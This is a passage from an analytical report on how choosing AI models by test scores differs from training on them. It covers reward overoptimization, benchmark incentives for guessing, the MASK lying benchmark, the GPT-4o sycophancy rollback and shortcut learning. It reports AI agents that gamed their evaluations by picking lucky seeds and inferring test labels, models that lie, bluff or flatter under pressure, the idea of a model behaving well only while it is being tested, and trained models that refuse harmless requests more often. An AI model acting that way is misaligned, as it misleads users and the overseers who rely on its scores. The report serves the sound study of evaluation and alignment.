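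The causal form shows the difference between training and selection most clearly. Suppose well-informed writers produce both longer and better answers. Picking the longest of several existing answers will then tend to yield a better one, but training a model to write longer answers may yield only padding, because length never caused the quality. Training on an alignment test that is easy to get around fails in the same way.

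In the adversarial form, someone games the measure, like the applicants who faked their personality tests. A model would be doing the same if it recognized an alignment test and behaved well only while taking it. Rejecting models that fail the test doesn't protect against such a model, because it passes without any training on the test.

### Best-of-n and the limits of a learned score

Selection can fail badly without any training if the pool is large enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the classic evidence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Since collecting human judgments is expensive, they used one large "gold" reward model in place of the human and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They could then optimize a language model's answers for a small model's score and check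 how the gold model scored the results.

The experiment optimized for the small reward model's score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest, which leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. Both methods raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, while the small model's score kept rising.

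To measure how hard they had searched, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the chosen answers differ from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-n it equals

$$K=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 2.0 for a choice among 20 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could safely search further with them.

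Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the extremal form. The search finds answers unlike those the small model learned from, and the small model scores them inaccurately. They saw no adversarial form, and they thought their models were too weak to attempt it. Ordinary noise can't explain the decline, because with bell-shaped errors a higher score always means a higher expected gold score.

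Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain. But when the researchers plotted the gold score against the small model's score, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher. So training was not clearly worse than selection for a given rise in the score. It may still be more dangerous in practice, because a developer can easily keep training, while best-of-n needs exponentially more answers to go further.

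A later result shows how much the quality of the score limits both methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and a search with a KL divergence of at most $K$. If the answers' true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain can't exceed

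$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. For best-of-n, $K$ is roughly $\log n$, so the first limit grows with the size of the pool in about the same slow way as the selection intensity of a top scorer. The second limit depends on the data. Once a search has used up what the comparisons can reveal, searching harder can't raise the ceiling and may pick up errors instead.

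Aouad and colleagues tested the second limit with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they measured the best gain from choosing among up to 8,192 answers. This gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the proportion were exact, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would raise the gain by only about 41%. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fit almost as well.

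Best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning gave nearly the same results. However, the idealized form only reweights answers the original model had already written, so it is closer to selection than to real training. A trained model can produce answers its original version would almost never have given, and in that case the results of training and selection may differ more.

### Selecting at every step and training overall

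Most development falls between choosing among finished models and training toward the score. A developer might try ten data mixtures, keep the one that scores best, vary it ten ways, and repeat. Each round is selection, and over many rounds the process works like slow training on the score. A hidden trait can shift from round to round, as the breeder's equation describes, and the new variations can also introduce ways of scoring well that the original pool didn't contain.

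Eicher (2026) simulated this difference in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each model held a set of "beliefs," and each belief affected a test score and a separate true value. Some beliefs were deceptive, scoring well but doing harm. Models with better scores left more copies in the next generation. When the copies were exact, the average score under strong selection ended at 0.70. When the copies could also pick up new beliefs at random, it reached 0.96. The true value of these models fell slightly, from −0.06 to −0.08, as selection became stronger.

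The best results came from a version in which the evaluators got better at recognizing true value and updated the test to target common deceptive beliefs, while the models kept changing. True value rose and deceptive beliefs became rarer, without lowering scores. Updating the test alone lowered true value. Eicher built the deceptive beliefs into the simulation, so it can't establish how common such shortcuts are in real models. It does show why new variation matters. A search through exact copies can do no better than the best model it started with, a limit that can help or harm.

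### What carried over when AI agents did the searching

Anthropic has published two studies in which AI agents searched for better training methods by trying them and checking the scores. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days.

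Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods did on other tasks. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, they found a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

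The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so they used the test set to guide their search. Some tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting settings of a training run), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from the change in score.

The second study used separate benchmarks for optimization and checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection). For each fault, the agents usually tried 150 to 220 training methods on a small model. They could see the model's scores on three to five benchmarks but not the questions, and the researchers withheld a further benchmark from them. The researchers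 also ran an audit in which another AI model invented new situations and rated the worst behavior from 1 to 10.

On the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults, though the amount of improvement that carried over varied greatly. The table likewise gives the audit results as a share of the gap between the untrained model's rating and the best possible rating.

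| What the agents optimized | Gap closed there | Gap closed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Several prompt-injection benchmarks | 79% | 86% on the audit |
| Several deception benchmarks | 82% | 28% on the audit |
| One prompt-injection benchmark | 71% | −12% and 2% on two unseen benchmarks |

Optimizing for a single benchmark produced almost no general improvement. Chen and colleagues repeated that experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Each team optimized for a different benchmark and did well on it, but the average change on benchmarks it hadn't seen was at most 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

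Even with several benchmarks, the last gains in benchmark score may have improved behavior little. On deception, the winning method had an audit rating of 5.7 and a mid-ranked method had 5.4, where lower is better. The untrained model had 7.5, and one of the worst-ranked methods had 8.1, although its benchmark score had improved. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two faults, so they treat it as an open question whether improvements in behavior level off as benchmark scores rise. They would be expected to level off if early gains in score come from real changes in behavior and later ones come increasingly from luck and the details of particular benchmarks.

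The agents' methods also had side effects that the score didn't measure. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their instruction-following test had 200 prompts and could miss a drop of 11 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop is within its margin of error, but if the training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. That figure is calculated as if the ten results were independent, which they aren't quite, because all the models answered the same prompts.

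A larger experiment had a clearer drawback. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, using the audit as their score. The best method that Chen and colleagues accepted scored 21.6 out of 100. They rejected another that scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten faults, because the model had begun refusing more harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected in that run, 69 had this problem. Without that check, choosing the top score would have given them a model that was safer by most of the ten measures but less helpful.

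## Honesty when accuracy or approval decides

Developers mostly choose models by how many questions they answer correctly and how much users like them. Either measure can favor dishonesty, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer and many people enjoy flattery. When candidate models differ mainly in knowledge, the most accurate one will usually also give the fewest false answers, but when they know about the same amount, selecting for accuracy favors the one that bluffs most.

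### Why guessing raises a score

Two hypothetical models can each answer 70% of a test's questions correctly without guessing. Model A answers "I don't know" to the rest, while model B guesses and is right a quarter of the time. B scores 77.5% and A scores 70%, so a developer who chooses by accuracy picks B, even though 22.5% of B's answers are false and none of A's are.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most AI tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". When wrong answers lose no points, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, can give partial credit, but it may score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

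Adding one honesty test to the others may not change which model wins. A developer can easily stop a model from opening too many replies with "Certainly" because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, that habit has little effect on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly all of those tests.

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p-(1-p)L$ points from answering. That is more than zero only if

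$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make guessing pay only above a confidence threshold $t$, the test's makers therefore set the penalty at $L=t/(1-t)$. Here are the scores of A and B on 100 questions under different penalties:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Model A (admits ignorance) | Model B (guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 77.5 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 55 |
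| 3 | 75% | 70 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | 70 | −125 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the penalty, as some national exams do. A test taker who knows the penalty can decide when a guess is worth the risk.

### When accuracy picks the bluffer

A and B know equally much, which is rarely true of real candidates. Let a candidate know a share $k$ of the answers, guess on a share $g$ of the remaining questions, and guess right with probability $q$. Its accuracy $a$ and its share of false answers $f$ are then

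$$a=k+(1-k)\,g\,q,\qquad f=(1-k)\,g\,(1-q).$$

If candidate models differ only in knowledge, the most accurate one gives the fewest false answers. But if they differ only in how often they guess, each percentage point of accuracy gained by guessing adds $(1-q)/q$ percentage points of false answers, where $q$ is the fraction of guesses that are right. For example, if a quarter of the guesses are right, each point of accuracy gained adds three points of false answers.

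In most pools, models differ in both knowledge and guessing. Around $k=70\%$, $g=50\%$ and $q=25\%$, accuracy and false answers are positively correlated only if the standard deviation of guessing is more than about 4.4 times that of knowledge. If the standard deviation of knowledge is 2 points, for example, that of guessing has to be about 9. By the shift formula, picking the top scorer raises the expected share of false answers only when this correlation is positive.

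Models on public leaderboards differ greatly in knowledge. Late checkpoints from one training run, or versions of one model with different fine-tuning, have mostly the same knowledge and may differ mainly in how readily they guess. Choosing by accuracy is therefore more likely to select a less honest model when a company compares versions of its own model than when someone compares models on a leaderboard.

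### An experiment with four models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce false answers on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and otherwise declines to answer. The shares of false answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

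| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with check | False answers, normal | False answers, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the false answers in three models and a third in Claude, but it lowered accuracy in all four. A developer choosing by accuracy between versions of the same model with and without the check would always choose the one without it.

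Across all eight versions, the correlation between accuracy and false answers is only 0.08, because the models also differ in knowledge. Someone who chose the most accurate version would get Gemini 3 Pro without the check, which gave false answers to 28% of the questions, close to the average of 26%. Gemini with the check is the second most accurate version and gave the fewest false answers of all.

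The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. When the models were told that a wrong answer cost one point, their net scores (correct minus wrong) rose by 3 to 20 points per 100 questions, even without the check. So the models can hold back some guesses when they know the cost. They still guessed too often. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. Once the questions stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of declining.)

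### Objections

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. As models learn more, the reward for guessing therefore shrinks but doesn't disappear. It equals $(1-k)\,q$, which is 7.5 points for a model that knows 70% of the answers and 1.25 points for one that knows 95%, and even 1.25 points can decide a close ranking.

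A test that states a penalty may also poorly reflect ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be before it answers. A model could learn to hold back whenever it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing otherwise. The right penalty also varies, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful replies such as "probably, but check".

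Knowing that an incentive exists doesn't tell us how much of the problem it causes. In the researchers' own theory, hallucination begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the data contain no errors. According to the theory, scoring by accuracy discourages developers from removing such errors later, but the theory provides no estimate of how many they would remove under better scoring.

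Developers also don't always choose the most accurate model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so accuracy on this test can't have been decisive.

### Results from tests that penalize wrong answers

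Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In the notation above, that rate is

$$\frac{g(1-q)}{1-gq},$$

which doesn't contain $k$. The hallucination rate therefore measures bluffing separately from knowledge, and it would be 0% for model A and 100% for model B.

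Two models from late 2025 differed in much the same way as A and B, though less clearly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. Gemini therefore gave false answers to about 41% of the questions and Claude to about 33%. Gemini still had the better net score. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini's 13 points put it first among 40 models, only four of which scored above zero. Claude would have been the better choice for a user to whom a false answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

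In later results, from before the test's October 2026 revision, the top rank depended on whether false answers were penalized. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, with 67%, but GPT-6 Astra first on net score, with 44 points to Fable's 43. Fable therefore answered about 24% of the questions falsely. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, so it answered at most 65% of the questions correctly and at most about 21% falsely.

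On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference is its share of false answers, about 12%, which is half its predecessor's share on the older questions. The two versions of the test aren't directly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't explain the improvement, because it removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. Familiarity with published questions probably doesn't explain it either, since net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

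Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer fairly often when it should decline to answer. Its figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest in the table. Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 65%, or it would rank among the top three on net score. If its accuracy were 60%, Carbon would answer about 1.6% of the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon would then score 55 and Fable 43.

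Choosing by the hallucination rate alone would also be a mistake, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Before the revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Lying about known facts

A bluffing model may not know that its answer is false. Lying means stating something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. An ordinary knowledge test can't detect lying, but *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures it separately from knowledge, using about 1,500 examples.

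Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a task with a reason to misstate the fact, such as writing a press release that would look better with a false figure. They then ask about the fact neutrally three times and treat what the model consistently says as its belief. If the model's statement in the task contradicts this belief, the model has lied, and if the belief is wrong, the model is inaccurate. A second AI model reads the answers. When people checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time.

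*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure that the tasks apply. Some tasks give the model a motive to deny a well-known fact or one it has learned in confidence. Others test whether it stands by an earlier falsehood, invents statistics, continues a draft that contains false claims or writes disinformation on request. The tasks all concern false statements, so they don't cover conduct such as blackmail or leaking documents.

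Ren and colleagues found that most leading models of early 2025 lied in more than a third of the examples. Grok 2 lied in 63%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, measured as the share of examples without a lie.

Those two figures also limit how accuracy and honesty can be related to each other. For any three rankings of the same models, the third correlation must lie between

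$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}=-0.52\pm0.39.$$

The rank correlation between accuracy and honesty in this pool is therefore between −0.91 and −0.13. At the middle value, the shift formula would put the most accurate of the 27 models about one standard deviation below average in honesty.

Part of this may come from how the test is scored. A model with no consistent belief about a fact has no belief to contradict, so the test scores that case as honest. Suppose two models each lie about half the facts they hold beliefs about. If the weaker one has beliefs about 50% of the facts and the stronger one about 90%, the weaker one lies in 25% of the examples and the stronger one in 45%. The stronger model scores as much less honest, although the two are equally willing to lie.

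Newer models did not always lie more than older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.6% against 33.4%), and DeepSeek-R1 lied less than DeepSeek-V3 (42.9% against 53.5%). GPT-4.5 Preview lied about as often as GPT-4o. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning. If they are right, a developer can make a capable model more honest but shouldn't expect greater capability alone to make it so.

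### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike accuracy, a model's approval score can rise without the model answering any question correctly. In April 2025 OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o that users liked in trials, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

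The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The new version did well on the standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and decided to launch.

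Later the same year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a less flattering account in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the company compared versions in user trials, and one labeled "HH" won because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone tried HH and warned that it was sycophantic, but management released it anyway.

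The two accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the newspaper, the tone team identified the exact problem, but OpenAI went with the trial results. In both accounts, people noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, and OpenAI relied on the numbers to decide.

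The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

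It is tempting to blame the whole episode on choosing by approval, but training had already changed the candidates. The increase in flattery from the old model to HH has two parts:

$$H_{\text{HH}}-H_{\text{old}}=(\bar{H}_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}})+(H_{\text{HH}}-\bar{H}_{\text{new}}),$$

where $H$ is how often a model flatters and $\bar{H}_{\text{new}}$ is the average of the new candidates. If the old model flattered in 10% of its replies, the new candidates averaged 25% and HH reached 30%, then training would account for 15 of the 20 points and choosing HH for five. OpenAI hasn't published figures like these, so nobody outside the company can say how large each part was. Its own explanation puts most of the weight on training.

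Selection also contributed in two ways that the formula leaves out. First, OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. If each of five changes raised the share of flattering replies by 3 percentage points, which a tester might easily overlook, together they would raise it by 15 points. OpenAI suspects that something like this happened. Second, the company could have kept the old model, and the user trial was a large part of why it didn't.

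The trial was a weak check on this update because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. Training had pushed the model toward replies that earn a thumbs-up, and the trial then counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. A model that has learned to please people by flattering them will do well on all of these. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, by a former leader of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, makes the simpler criticism that the company hadn't run the right tests.

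Return visits were a doubtful measure of benefit, so a company that picks the version people return to most can't assume it is picking the one that helps them most. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT had already surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use did the harm, because lonely or troubled people may simply use a chatbot more.

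The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the harm done by choosing HH, which was widely available for only a few days. The version that replaced it also had problems with flattery.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback, which addresses the training signal. A few days later, the company announced changes to how it chooses models. It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and could now block a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight,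 let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the newspaper's article at length, reports that experts agreed it was safer but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. So OpenAI could now stop a launch because a model was too flattering, but it still had a reason to tolerate some flattery because it wanted users to return.

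### Flattery in two generations of Gemini

Choosing stronger models does not always make flattery worse. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) found at least one generation of Google's Gemini in which the larger model, Pro, was no more sycophantic than the smaller one, Flash. The audit tested eight versions of Gemini with 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or false agreement. An AI judge rated 8,830 replies for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

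| Generation | Pro, all prompts | Flash, all prompts | Pro, requests for praise | Flash, requests for praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 4.15 | 3.66 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 3.19 to 3.29 | 2.64 |

Overall, the larger model went from somewhat more sycophantic than the smaller one to slightly less. When users asked for praise of their intelligence or abilities, however, it remained clearly worse. (The averages for all prompts include runs with added instructions against flattery, while the figures for praise don't, so the two halves of the table aren't on the same footing.)

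The instructions mattered much more than the choice between Pro and Flash. A short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average rating across all versions from 2.21 to 1.16, a drop several times the difference between Pro and Flash in either generation. A buyer who has picked the more flattering model can therefore undo much of the damage by adding such an instruction.

The audit also suggests why ordinary safety tests miss flattery. Whether a reply refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in its sycophancy rating. In one case, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow", and the model called the user a visionary. The request was harmless, so a test of refusals would not have flagged the reply.

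These results are less secure than they may seem from the number of replies. Keough worked alone and used a Gemini model as the main judge, which was also one of the models tested. A judge from DeepSeek gave lower ratings on average, so the Gemini judge doesn't seem to have been lenient. The five people who checked the ratings included Keough and three family members.

### Truthfulness and reasoning in small and large models

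In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) reports an even sharper reversal between small and large models. Amin compared scores on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, with scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The correlation between the two scores was −0.989 across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). It was above +0.78 among large models from other families, and +0.72 among 34 leading models from ten developers.

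Anyone who chose a Pythia model by its reasoning score would have picked one of the least truthful, but the same rule would tend to pick a truthful model among today's leaders. Ren and colleagues describe a similar shift on TruthfulQA, where models repeated misconceptions more often as they grew, and still larger ones then did better.

Amin estimates that the relationship in Pythia changes sign at about 3.5 billion parameters, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. That range extends past the largest Pythia model, so the evidence for a change of sign comes mostly from other model families. Size isn't the only factor, since models trained on carefully selected data, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed no negative relationship at any size tested.

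TruthfulQA tests whether a model knows that popular beliefs are false, not whether it lies. Larger models know more, which helps them do well on it. A model can therefore score higher on TruthfulQA and still lie more often on MASK, which tests whether it keeps to what it knows when a task gives it a reason to lie.

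## Robustness under changed conditions

A model can do well on a test and then fail at the same task because the photos come from a different camera or users phrase their requests differently. Robustness here means performance that holds when inputs differ from those in the test, not resistance to harmful requests. The top scorer is usually also robust if the candidates differ mainly in skill, but it may be one of the most fragile if they differ mainly in how much they rely on clues that work only in data like the test's.

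### How a shortcut raises a score

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognize cows and camels. If the cows in its training photos usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, the model may learn to look at the ground, which is then called a shortcut feature or spurious feature. It will still do well on new photos of the same kind, but may fail on a cow at the beach. Testing on photos kept out of training doesn't expose the problem if they come from the same source as the training photos. Researchers therefore distinguish in-distribution (or ordinary) accuracy, on data like the training data, from out-of-distribution (or shifted) accuracy, on data that differ.

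*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates the effect with colored shapes. A model that used only shape was right about 85% of the time on both the training and shifted data. Another model could also use color, which matched the correct answer in 98% of the training examples but only 2% of the shifted ones. That model's accuracy fell from close to 99% in training to 14% on the shifted data.

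A simple model shows when such a shortcut misleads someone choosing by score. Suppose a candidate follows color on a share $c$ of the examples and shape on the rest, and reads shapes correctly with probability $s$. If color matches the answer with probability $p$ in ordinary data and $1-p$ in shifted data, the two accuracies are

$$A_{\text{ord}}=(1-c)\,s+c\,p,\qquad A_{\text{shift}}=(1-c)\,s+c\,(1-p).$$

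With $s=85\%$ and $p=98\%$, a model loses about 6.4 points of shifted accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy it gains by following color, whereas reading shapes better raises both. In a pool where candidates follow color on about 20% of examples, the two accuracies are positively correlated only if the standard deviation of skill at reading shapes is more than about 0.4 times that of reliance on color.

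The grader can also use a shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models meant to judge answers about images had partly learned to judge the text alone. This shortcut worked on ordinary tests but failed when the test conditions shifted. Correcting it raised average accuracy in six shifted settings from 68.1% to 78.5%. A developer who picks checkpoints with an uncorrected grader may be selecting for whatever the shortcut rewards.

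### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that selection is harmless is several years old and comes from image models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy under changed conditions against its ordinary accuracy. After they stretched the scales near 0% and 100%, the points often lay almost exactly on a rising straight line. Among 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photos, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

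Nearly all the models lost accuracy on the new data, but they kept roughly the same ranking. On several datasets, models fell along a line when their accuracy under changed conditions was plotted against their ordinary accuracy. Changing a model's settings, the amount of training data or the length of training only moved it along that line. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy would then also get nearly the best accuracy under changed conditions.

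The linear trend did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on images from a new hospital. The trend also did not hold for some artificial distortions, such as random noise added to photos.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most tests showing the line are too easy because the shortcuts still work in the shifted data. For example, a new set of photos collected in the same way as the old one probably still shows most cows on grass. If they are right, the line reflects the design of these tests more than it predicts how models will perform when a shortcut fails.

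An average over all the shifted data can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes a method for finding groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary data do worse. These groups sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test data. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs. Because the method deliberately searches for such groups, its results show how much an average can hide but don't indicate how a typical group of patients would fare.

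### Equal scores, unequal robustness

Models with the same score can differ widely in robustness. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their ImageNet accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores on pixelated photos follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 would be about 25% and the worst about 14%.

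D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for this situation, in which many different models fit the ordinary data equally well and neither training nor the ordinary test favors the robust ones. Among the 50 classifiers, ImageNet accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on distorted photos, and every 95% interval for the correlation included zero. Choosing the top scorer was therefore close to picking at random for robustness.

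This is compatible with Miller's nearly perfect line. If the spread of scores among near-identical models is a fiftieth of the spread across a whole field, range restriction alone cuts a correlation of 0.998 to about 0.3. A buyer can therefore learn a lot about robustness from ordinary accuracy when comparing very different image models, but a developer comparing almost identical ones learns little.

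The same problem appeared in medical models. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning, but their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Some copies of a skin-condition model seemed to perform less evenly across skin types than others, although the evidence was weaker because some groups were small.

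Underspecification differs from a real conflict between score and robustness. D'Amour and colleagues describe such a conflict in a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected what the doctors knew, so ignoring them would have lowered accuracy on the ordinary test. With the 50 image classifiers, by contrast, a developer could have chosen the one that did best on pixelated photos and given up almost no accuracy on ordinary photos.

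### When better scores mean worse robustness

Until 2022, large comparisons of image and language models had found few cases where accuracy on data unlike the training data fell as accuracy on data similar to it rose. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several by looking more closely at individual models and training runs.

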